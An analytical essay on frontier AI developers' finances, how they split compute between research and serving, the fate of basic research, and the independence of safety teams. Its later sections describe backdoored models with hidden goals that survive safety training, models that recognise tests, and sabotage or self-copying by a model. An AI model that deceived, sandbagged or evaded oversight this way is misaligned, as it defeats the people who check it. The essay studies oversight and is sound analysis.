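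*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes Anthropic's spending on computing. The table, in billions of dollars, combines figures that Anthropic reported with two that Tom's Hardware calculated.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | Anthropic |
| Computing and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | Anthropic |
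| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | 1.02 | 2.38 | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

The last row is the computing bill minus the whole cost of revenue and the highest plausible cost of free access, so the true figure could be larger. It comes to about 66 per cent of the bill in 2026. Serving took at most 27 per cent, down from 44 per cent a year earlier.

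Anthropic recognises these expenses "as compute becomes available to us", as quoted by Tom's Hardware, rather than when a finished model starts to earn money. This is the treatment in the left-hand column of the booking example. The choice of treatment can change whether a company appears to make a profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If its final runs took the same share of research computing as those Denain and Wu studied, between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent, they cost very roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion. Capitalising them could have removed most or all of the loss, before any amortisation of earlier models.

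By the same rough estimate, Anthropic spent far more on training, research and internal use than the $2.38 billion it spent on serving. But serving probably cost more than the final training runs alone, so serving a popular model can take more computing than training it.

Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but it is a poor measure of training spending. Hindustan Times attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to notes that investors can exchange for shares. Those notes became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss.

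Anthropic added its unaudited third-quarter results on 2 November. Revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as attributing this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Computing and infrastructure cost $18.81 billion over the nine months, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous six months.

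OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited statements for 2025, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the headline figures as $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. About 81 per cent of the cost of revenue and close to half of all costs went to Microsoft.

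Those two shares suggest that OpenAI divides Microsoft's charges between research and serving customers. Half of $34 billion is about $17 billion. If all of that had been for serving customers, the cost of revenue would have been about $21 billion, far more than revenue. Microsoft probably supplied much of the computing for research too.

The accounts partly support the claim that the stages have merged. They combine research and development in one item, as most companies' accounts do, and include the final training run with the experimental ones. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because US rules would require nearly the same treatment at a drug company. OpenAI and Anthropic both still list serving as a separate item, which fits the view that inference is the closest thing these companies have to a factory.

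### What a shared pool of chips conceals

Western Electric bought its own machinery, so a telephone factory's costs were fairly easy to distinguish from a laboratory's. Anthropic, however, runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic allocates computing to wherever it thinks it will be most productive.

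Managers partly decide where the boundary between serving and research falls. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. If it moved chips from an experiment to waiting customers, the cost of serving would rise and the cost of research would fall, with no change in the total. Tom's Hardware suspects that a shortage of computing, and not just efficiency, kept the cost of serving low.

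Dividing the cost of computing is also difficult because computing rented at short notice costs more. Imagine a company with 80 units of computing on long contracts at $1 million each and 20 rented at short notice for $3 million each. The pool costs $140 million, and customers' requests use 30 units. The chips do the same work however the company divides the cost, but the cost of serving customers changes. At the average price, it is $42 million. An accountant who thinks the customers made the extra rental necessary would charge them for all 20 expensive units and 10 cheap ones, or $70 million. One who thinks the experiments could have waited would charge them for 30 cheap units, or $30 million.

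In this invented example, short-term rental made up about half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter. An outsider comparing its serving costs with another developer's would need to know how each company sets its internal price for a chip-hour and how many chip-hours each activity used.

Future spending is even harder to divide between training models and serving them. Rijo reports that Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Some of these contracts run for many years, and the company can't yet know how much of the capacity it will use for each purpose.

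Internal use is even harder to identify in the accounts. When a paying customer asks Claude to write a program, the computing is a cost of revenue. The same request from a free user seems to count as marketing, and from an Anthropic engineer it counts as research and development, along with training. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so staff must be using a good deal of inference. But that percentage measures code, not computing, and the accounts don't list the cost of internal use separately. Some of this use is surely part of research, as when an agent runs an experiment, but some may be closer to ordinary office software.

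Readers also cannot find out how much of the research is basic. International standards require a company to disclose the total R&D it expensed, and US rules are similar, but neither requires a breakdown by purpose. A company can therefore combine a study of how models represent grammar, a trial to choose next month's training data, and the work of safety teams in a single figure.

The US government asks companies to split their R&D spending into basic research, applied research and development in its annual survey of business R&D, using definitions close to the OECD's. It keeps each company's answers confidential and publishes only totals for whole industries. A frontier developer may therefore have to report an estimate of its basic research spending that its investors and the public never see.

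## What happens to basic research

Frontier developers don't publish figures for basic research, so outsiders have to judge how it is doing from the companies' incentives and visible actions. Many people expect basic research to shrink when the work that produces knowledge also makes the product.

1. Research and product work use the same chips and many of the same people.
2. Product work brings in money that managers can measure, often within weeks.
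3. Nobody can say in advance what basic research will bring in, and it may bring in nothing for years.
4. When chips or people are short, managers therefore give them to product work first.

The first step of the argument holds for chips at Anthropic, where research and waiting customers draw on the same pool. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, lists the inability to secure enough computing among the major risks Anthropic named. The rest of the argument depends on how much a company gives up when a researcher uses a chip that could have been serving customers.

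### What a dollar of serving earns

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers:

$$\frac{16.29}{2.38} \approx 6.8.$$

Each dollar spent on serving the model came with about $6.80 of revenue. If additional spending on serving brought in revenue at the same rate, using $10 million of computing for an experiment instead would cost the company $68 million in sales. Few studies of how networks learn grammar would be worth that much to it.

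But $6.80 is an average, and the next dollar spent on serving would probably earn less, because a company may have to lower its price for everybody to sell more. Suppose it serves 100 units that cost $1 each and sell for $6.80, and can sell ten more only by cutting the price by 5 per cent. Revenue rises from $680 to about $711, so spending another $10 on serving brings in about $31, or $3.10 per dollar. Anthropic may not need to cut prices while customers are waiting, though it made its newer models cheaper to use in September.

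Some of the revenue also doesn't grow with use. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue was usage-based, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), but a customer on a fixed subscription pays the same for twice as many questions. Based on percentages that Tom's Hardware calculated, partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, which lowers the average from $6.80 to about $5.50.

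The third quarter gives a rough idea of how far the revenue from an added dollar of computing can fall below the average. In the second quarter Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, including research. Revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), so the computing bill must have been about $5.6 billion. In the third quarter revenue rose by a little over $5 billion and the computing bill by about $4.3 billion, or only about $1.20 of new revenue for each new dollar of computing. That figure doesn't measure the return on serving alone, because some of the new chips went to research, Anthropic paid more for those it rented at short notice, and customers' demand and the models also changed.

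The biggest problem with the $6.80 figure is that it counts research's contribution as serving's. Customers paid for answers from models that researchers had to develop first, and most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. A company that moved all its research chips to serving would do very well for a few months, but then its models would be outdated.

Anthropic's managers seem to have understood this. Serving's share of the computing bill fell to about a quarter within a year, even though customers were waiting. So the fourth step is wrong if "product work" means serving. Research as a whole did well in the competition for chips. If basic research is losing chips, it is probably losing them to other research that should improve the next model.

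It is hard to calculate whether basic research is a better use of chips than improving or serving current models. Imagine that a $10 million basic research project has some small chance of leading to $1 billion of revenue, and that the same chips would bring in $31 million if the company used them for its current models. The project is the better bet if its chance of success is above 3.1 per cent. No research manager can tell a 2 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one, so the decision will depend on the manager's taste or on how willing the company is to take risks at the time.

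### OpenAI's bets

OpenAI is the best-documented case. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report based on accounts from ten current and former employees, reported that the company was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused, or received too little to find out whether an idea worked. One former senior employee recalled feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

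Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing and investment, and that researchers had themselves started hundreds of projects on questions beyond any single product.

Both accounts could be true, because Chen did not say how much of the foundational research was on language models, and the employees did not say that research on language models was short of chips. Chen also linked the long-term work to a definite goal, an automated researcher. Under the OECD's definitions, much of the research with such a goal would be applied research, or at most oriented basic research, however long it takes. A company could therefore use most of its computing power for "foundational research" in Chen's sense and very little for basic research in the OECD's.

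The best-documented case is Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning and left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. According to people close to him, OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and computing power, and he reached a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

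This case does not fit the argument about product work well. Continuous learning would be very useful in a product, so Tworek's project did not lose out for lack of a commercial use. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models more promising. Pachocki may have been right. But at a merged company the chief scientist's favourite method is also the one that earns the money, and it is hard for anybody, perhaps including the chief scientist, to tell how much of the confidence in that method comes from the money it earns.

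OpenAI was also narrowing its research before it had much of a product to protect. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company wound down its first robotics team in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later explained that there was too little data from robots and that other methods offered a more efficient path to human-like AI. Commercial pressure can't explain much of that decision, since an organisation that believes it has found the best method will concentrate on it even without such pressure.

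The later reorganisations affected products as well as research. In spring 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, and split up OpenAI for Science, which built tools for scientists. The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026) reported that the heads of both efforts left in April. One of them, Bill Peebles, wrote that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term", by which he presumably meant keeping a variety of projects going. But Sora was a product as well as a research project, and it used a lot of computing power. In closing it, OpenAI chose more profitable products over a less profitable one. By October the company was planning to bring it back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

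OpenAI disbanded its second robotics team in November 2026. The researchers joined the main research group under Chen, and the hardware and applied staff joined the product division. The company told Shao that at the start of the year its researchers had expected progress in robotics to come from video models such as Sora. Then they found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the change as a sign that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem".

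If OpenAI is right about that, closing the team was a sensible response to a research result, and roboticists now have a much stronger model to work with. The explanation is plausible, but it also suited a company under pressure to cut costs after a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in one quarter. If general models turn out to be limited in how well they can control robots, OpenAI will have no separate group with a reason to notice.

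### Meta's separate research group

Meta's arrangement was closer to that of Bell Labs. Its Fundamental AI Research group, FAIR, had its own staff and published a great deal, while other groups built the products. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in AI, and Fortune (2025) reported that FAIR was among the groups affected, along with product and infrastructure teams. Meta spared TBD Lab, the new group in charge of its large language models.

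Alexandr Wang, who ran Meta's AI division, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. That explanation could apply to any team, and the product teams lost people too. But according to Reporter.gr's *Meta*, sources told CNBC that FAIR, despite being a separate department, had been competing with the product groups for computing power. Kelly's remedy, a separate manager, gives basic research little protection at a frontier developer unless that manager also controls some of the computing power.

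The following month Yann LeCun, who had set up FAIR in 2013, announced that he was leaving to start a company. LeCun had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and wanted to build "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The timing may not be significant, since he would have had reason to leave any company that had staked its future on language models. Meta lost most of what it might have learned from his research, but the work continued after he left, and everyone else may still benefit from it if investors keep funding it.

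### Findings that stay inside

A company can also do basic research and keep the results secret. A finding about training is worth more to a competitor than most Bell Labs discoveries were, because the competitor can use it without rebuilding a factory. A company that read a paper on transistors in 1950 still had to learn to grow crystals, but an AI company that reads about a better way to mix training data can try it on small models that week and use it in its next training run.

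Google saw a competitor benefit from its published research when OpenAI based GPT on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research division, had introduced stricter review of papers and a six-month delay for those on generative AI that it considered strategic. Google DeepMind said its teams could still publish and contribute to research elsewhere.

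A six-month delay matters less in biology than in language model research, where a method may be out of date by the time the paper appears. The delay also falls on the research most closely connected to the product. A study with no conceivable use should pass review easily, so the policy most affects what Stokes called use-inspired basic research. The company still gains the knowledge, but outsiders can't check or build on it.

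A different pressure applies to research on what the product does to people. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025 after suggesting that its economic research was turning into promotion. Capacity's *Wave of departures hits OpenAI* says that he reportedly sent colleagues an email alleging that the company hesitated to publish studies that might put AI in a bad light. This is one person's allegation, but it would not be surprising at any large company, whether or not it merges research with production. Tobacco and drug companies had the same motive, and they kept their laboratories well away from their factories.

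### What the product pays for

The opposing argument is that sharing chips helps basic research. A university physicist may be free to choose questions but can't train a frontier model just to see what happens, while a researcher at Anthropic can study one that customers have already paid for.

In the first half of 2025 Anthropic had about $0.14 billion left after the cost of serving, while its training, research and internal use took at least $1.2 billion of computing, so investors were paying for nearly all of it. A year later it had almost $14 billion left, more than twice what it spent on computing for research. Other costs still pushed the company into a small operating loss, but income from customers could have covered all the computing its researchers used. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* similarly argues that regular use makes income more predictable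 and so supports long-term investment.

Money is not the tightest constraint on basic research. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Muppidi and Hirsch report that the interest alone came to more than $1 billion in six months. Most of that money will go on chips, but a company in this position could hire several hundred mathematicians with little effect on its finances.

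The shortage of chips may not last either. Many of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it. If demand grew more slowly than the company expects, it could lend the idle chips to researchers and lose almost no sales. Basic research could then get more computing because the business was doing worse. It might not get more people, though, since a company with unused chips and enormous bills is likely to be cutting staff.

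There is also some evidence that product teams don't choose the research. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the analyst Benedict Evans quotes Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of product. She says that Pachocki and Chen set the long-term direction, and that after months of work a researcher messages her about something "pretty cool" and asks how she will use it. Her description is hard to reconcile with a company in which product managers deny scientists resources. It fits Tworek's case well, since the chief scientist was the one who said no.

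In the essay *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, Philipp Dubach (2026) argues that science never needed the chatbot industry's money or data centres, and that it lost people and attention to chatbots. His main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Training it took about 11 days on 128 Google chips, which would cost roughly $1 million at the cloud price he uses. Anthropic spent that much on serving customers about every two hours in the first half of 2026.

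The comparison is unfair in one respect, because it sets the price of a final training run against a whole business, and final runs are usually the smaller part of research costs. The AlphaFold team spent years on the problem and must have trained many models before the one that worked. But even at 50 times the price, AlphaFold would have been cheap by the standards of a frontier developer. Dubach's example strengthens the argument about shared people but weakens the one about shared chips, because a project that needs so little computing can't be losing much to a shortage of it.

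Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that he would have "left it in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold". He led that protein research and now also runs the development of Google's Gemini models, and more chips will not give him more working hours. But he acknowledges that the commercial race has brought very fast progress and given everyone tools only a few months behind the best. Dubach reports both views and gives much more weight to the first.

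### Research on models and research with them

"Basic research" at a frontier developer can mean studying the models, using the models to study something else, or looking for a different way to build AI. The merger of research and product development affects these quite differently.

Of all basic research, the study of the models themselves is in the best position at these companies, because developing the product also produces the object of study. A company that didn't train large models would need to use someone else's. In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper on a "global workspace" in a language model. The paper is an example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain's many specialised processes share information by making it available in one common place. It is hard to think of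 a product plan that would depend on finding one in a language model.

Work like this can take little computing once the model exists. By the rule of thumb used earlier to compare inference with training, a researcher who passed 10 billion tokens through the largest K2-Horizon model would use about 1/4,500 of the computing used to pre-train it. Many interpretability methods also involve training extra networks to interpret the results, which can greatly increase the computing required. Even so, a developer with enough money for the model can nearly always fund this research too.

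A frontier AI company also has good reasons to do basic research. Knowing what a network is doing helps staff find out why it misbehaves, so the company can expect some practical benefit even from work that began as curiosity. The drawback is that researchers study the design the company sells, and they may mistake a property that all transformers share for a property of intelligence in general. Biologists had the same problem with mice, though they could more easily switch to another animal.

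The use of models for basic research has grown quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Pure mathematics clearly fits the OECD's definition of basic research, and producing so much of it this way required the computing and training methods that OpenAI developed for its products.

It is not yet known how much of this work is correct. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean check is strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, and then decide whether the theorem is interesting. That will take time because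 there are hundreds of papers in specialised fields.

The manuscripts also advertise the model, and mathematics is convenient for training and testing a model because a computer can often check the answers. If those benefits disappeared, OpenAI might become less interested in number theory. For now, its commercial and scientific interests align, and it would be wrong to call the result a squeeze on basic research. The company's scientific work continued after OpenAI for Science was split up. In the same month that the group's leader left, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model meant for research in biology and medicine.

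The benefits are likely to be greatest in fields where a model can propose an answer and somebody can check it quickly, as with a proof or a program. A field that has to wait three years for plants to grow gains less, and the company gets fewer results to show from helping it.

### Research on rival approaches

Merging research with product development probably harms the search for a different way to build AI. Tworek's continuous learning and LeCun's world models are both, at least in part, attempts to find one, and both men left their companies.

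One problem is that a new method has to compete with one on which companies have spent billions. Suppose the established method's error is $10C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing, and a rival's is $20C^{-0.1}$. The rival starts off worse but improves faster as computing increases.

| Units of computing | Error, established method | Error, rival method |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
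| 10,000 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 1 million | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 billion | 3.5 | 2.5 |

These numbers are invented, but they show what a researcher can miss with too few credits to test an idea properly. With 1,000 units, the rival looks hopeless. With enough for trials at both 1,000 and 10,000 units, the researcher can see that the rival's error fell by about a fifth while the other's fell by about a tenth, which is a good reason to try 100,000. Frontier developers know this, since they plan their own large runs from series of small ones.

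Some bad results do come from bad methods. Anyone whose idea fails at a small size can say that it would have worked at a larger one, and even an independent institute with a fixed supply of chips would have to refuse most of these people the chips to try. At a company where research and product development are merged, the chips have a very profitable alternative use, and the people who decide have built their careers on the established method. A successful rival method would also make much of the company's existing work worthless, though a company might prefer to discover such a method itself before a competitor did.

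Some researchers have left to start their own companies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that they would sell nothing before then. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that his company was not as far behind its larger rivals in computing power as it seemed, because they used so many of their chips to serve customers and divided the rest among many projects.

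Anthropic's figures suggest that Sutskever was too optimistic about this, since a larger rival can keep most of its chips for things other than serving users. His point about how companies divide the rest is stronger, because a small company that puts everything into one unusual idea may well give it more computing power than OpenAI would.

By the time of the interview, Safe Superintelligence had released no product, as it had promised, but Sutskever was already less firm about the plan. He still liked being free of day-to-day competition, but said he might change course if superintelligence took a long time, or because there was value in letting the world see and use powerful AI. DeepMind and OpenAI were both research organisations for years before they sold much, and neither stayed that way. Two cases don't establish a rule, but investors who put billions into a company will eventually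 want it to have something to sell.

Intel could manage with little basic research because others were doing it. Frontier developers may be able to rely on the new companies in the same way, and buy whichever one turns out to be right. But the new companies also need a lot of expensive computing, so they can continue their research only as long as their investors are willing to wait.

### Reserving some of the chips

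A frontier developer could protect unusual research by setting aside computing for it. Distressed Scientists' *The Next Bell Labs*, a blog essay, proposes that frontier developers house a broad research laboratory with a written charter that reserves 15 per cent of the GPU hours in a designated budget for exploration. The laboratory would publish a yearly account of how it used its computing. Counting in GPU hours is sensible because even a well-paid researcher can't do much without chips. When Kelly recommended at least 10 per cent for basic research, he was thinking mainly of people and equipment.

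If managers decide what counts as exploration under a quota, they can use the reserved hours for next year's product. If they don't, the laboratory may drift away from anything the company cares about, as Pierce feared at Bell Labs, and be the first thing cut in a bad year. The essay acknowledges that companies spending investors' money are more exposed to this than AT&T was.

The yearly account might be more useful than the quota. No frontier developer publishes how it divides research computing between improving its current kind of model, studying it, and trying something else. They also don't publish how many requests for computing they refuse, how large the refused projects were, or how many finished papers they hold back and for how long. Without those numbers, the evidence comes largely from people who were disappointed enough to leave and from executives whose job is to reassure investors.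 Researchers who got the chips they asked for have little reason to talk to journalists.

Even complete accounts would omit the projects that nobody proposed. A researcher who expects a refusal may never apply, and one who enjoys working on the main model may not want to do anything else. People work at frontier developers partly because they think language models are the most interesting thing to study. Sharing a pool of chips has done little damage if they all hold this view for good scientific reasons, but it makes it harder for any of them to find out if the view is wrong.

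## Whether safety teams can be independent

A safety team needs to examine the model its employer is about to sell, so it can't do its job by moving elsewhere, the way a researcher can leave to try a different method. The team usually also needs the company's chips, its unpublished records and help from the people who built the model, who want it released.

Independence here means being able to investigate, judge and report on a model without the approval of those who gain from its release. It has at least four parts, and a team can have some without the others.

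1. Reporting line: who appoints and can overrule the team, and whether it can stop a release or only advise against one.
2. Resources: whether the team controls its own money, staff and chips, or has to ask for them.
3. Access to information: whether it can see the training data, test results and incident reports as well as the finished model.
4. Distance from the work: whether the people judging the model also helped to make it.

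A company's directors could fairly quickly make a safety team more independent by having its head report to them, reserving some chips for its work and giving it access to the records. Separating the team from the people who train the model is harder at a frontier developer, because the people who know best how to test a model's behavior are often the ones who trained that behavior.

### A safety method that makes the product

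In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, for training a program towards a goal that nobody could write as a formula. In their best-known example, a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human judgements. The researchers meant the method as safety research, because a program that pursues a badly written goal can do damage.

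People first compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score, $r$, that accounts for those choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, each output has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives output A a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

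In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT came out later that year, and a technique for making AI do what people wanted turned out to be a large part of what customers would pay for.

Someone who designs a reward for honest answers is doing safety work and product development at once. When the company decides whether the model is honest enough to release, this person knows better than anyone where to look for weaknesses. But if they misunderstood honesty when designing the reward, the same misunderstanding will probably affect how they test the model. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o when it judged an update partly by the user ratings it had just trained on.

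Testers' distance from the people who train a model matters even when everyone is honest and has plenty of time, because testers who share the trainers' blind spots miss the same faults. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each group would overlook 30 per cent of the model's serious faults. If their blind spots are unrelated, only 9 per cent of the faults get past both groups ($0.3 \times 0.3$), but if their blind spots are identical, all 30 per cent do.

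Safety researchers can work closely with the people who train the product and still criticise their company's methods. In 2023 a reporter for the Vox article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* watched Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger explain a plan to train a deceptive version of Claude. The model would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden one, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether standard reinforcement learning from human feedback would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, warned him not to assume that it would fail.

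In 2024, Hubinger and his colleagues found that standard safety training often failed to remove hidden behaviour they had planted in models. Anthropic published the result even though it used such training on its own product. This is evidence that a safety team can report bad news about a method, but weaker evidence that it could report bad news about a particular model a week before launch, when the same finding would harm the company much more.

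### Drug factories, spacecraft and banks

In other industries, regulators expect this separation. US drug manufacturers must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs (21 CFR 211.22). The unit can review production records and must have adequate laboratory facilities for its tests. The Food and Drug Administration, which enforces the rules, expects the unit to be independent of production. In 2006 guidance, the agency accepted that one person might do both jobs in very limited circumstances, but recommended that someone outside production then periodically review that person's quality work.

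A chemist can test a tablet without help from the people who made it. The specification might require between 95 and 105 per cent of the stated dose, and any competent laboratory will get about the same result. No similar specification exists for a model's honesty, and writing one takes much of the same knowledge as training the model. A frontier developer could still give its safety team the authority that a drug maker's quality unit has. The team could refuse to release a model until its makers had run every required test and explained any odd results, even if the team understood the model less well than they did.

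At NASA the problem was who paid the engineers and whose schedule they worked to. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. The board wanted the authority to be funded directly by NASA headquarters and to have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

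This arrangement suits AI better than the drug rule does, because the authority's members would be engineers who knew the vehicle. They needed independence from the budget and schedule more than from the engineering. A frontier developer's board could pay experienced training staff to set limits on a model's behaviour and decide on exceptions. But NASA headquarters could protect an engineer's independence largely by paying their salary, whereas a safety researcher also needs chips that the company could use for its next model. The shuttle's design also changed slowly, while a developer may change its training data or rewards every week, so an authority that looked only at the finished model would miss most of the decisions.

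Banks use statistical models to set prices and estimate losses, and a wrong model can lose them a lot of money. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on checking these models. They generally wanted validation done by people who had not developed the model, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. They acknowledged that developers and users might be best placed to do some of the work, but wanted an independent party to review it critically. They called the aim "effective challenge" and said it depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence.

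The banking arrangement is the easiest of the three to transfer. A developer's training staff could run a test while other people chose it, read the logs and decided what the result meant. The method is limited, though, because a validator at a frontier developer can't train a second frontier model for comparison, whereas a bank's validator can often build a simple rival model on an ordinary computer. The bank's validator also eventually finds out how many borrowers defaulted, but some of the most important behaviour of a frontier model, such as sabotage that it can hide, may not show up in any readily available record.

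### The case for working beside the builders

Separating safety teams from development as strictly as the drug industry does would have considerable drawbacks for a frontier developer. A safety team that sees only the finished model can only recommend whether to release it, after the company has already paid to train it. A team that works with the training staff can object to a dataset before anyone uses it, or suggest a reward that is harder to cheat. It also learns things that nobody would think to write in a report, such as which results the training staff privately distrust.

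Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case for outsiders. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester with only ordinary access to a model can't tell whether the company monitors all uses of it, or how staff respond to a warning. A model can also recognise a test and behave differently, so testers need ways to examine more than its answers. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator and sells a monitoring product, so it would gain if companies accepted the argument. The argument is still sound, and it also applies to the company's own safety staff.

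Skill is another reason to keep the groups close. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to alignment (making a model's conduct match what people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. In November 2026 it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Few people outside a frontier developer would know as much about how training goes wrong. But these people built the training system, so some will presumably be looking for faults in their own recent work.

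Anthropic makes a more general argument for combining the work. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the company says in its draft prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. The argument has some merit, since researchers can't study how a model conceals its plans if the model is too weak to make any. But if every better product helps with safety, it is hard to say when the company should choose safety over a better product. A safety team that fully accepts the argument has little reason to object to the next model.

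The main argument against embedded safety teams is that their members could lose money by reporting problems. Employees of frontier developers commonly own shares, which can lose value quickly. Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading on 19 November and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. An employee with $1 million of shares at the peak would have had about $650,000. AI shares in general had been falling, so Anthropic's own decisions may have had little to do with the drop. But employees who have seen their shares lose a third of their value within two weeks will understand that a bad safety report could also cost them money.

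Whether a safety team is independent matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. A safety researcher who found a model trying to copy itself to another company's servers would surely report it. The harder case is a model that does something slightly worrying in 2 per cent of tests, with a plausible innocent explanation and 200 colleagues waiting to launch. Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, but they still have a reason to want those shares to be worth a lot.

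A safety team that must ask research managers for chips every month is under further pressure, because it has to consider how they received its last report. If it gets too few chips, it may repeat a test fewer times or use a smaller model. The team may therefore be unable to run an inconvenient experiment properly, even if nobody forbids it.

### Chips for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which aimed to find ways within four years to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI tried to settle how much computing the team would get by promising it 20 per cent of what the company had secured up to that point.

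The promise covered a fixed amount of computing, not a share of later growth, so it was smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and gave the team its 20 units evenly over four years, or 5 units a year. If the company was using 200 units a year by the end, the team would be getting 2.5 per cent.

The team does not seem to have received even the fixed amount. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the commitment and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Most of this comes from people with a grievance, but OpenAI published no figures to contradict them.

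OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups, saying that this would integrate the work more deeply. This is the argument for embedded teams, and OpenAI's managers may have believed it. But the reorganisation also removed the only group that could ask what had happened to the 20 per cent of computing power promised to it.

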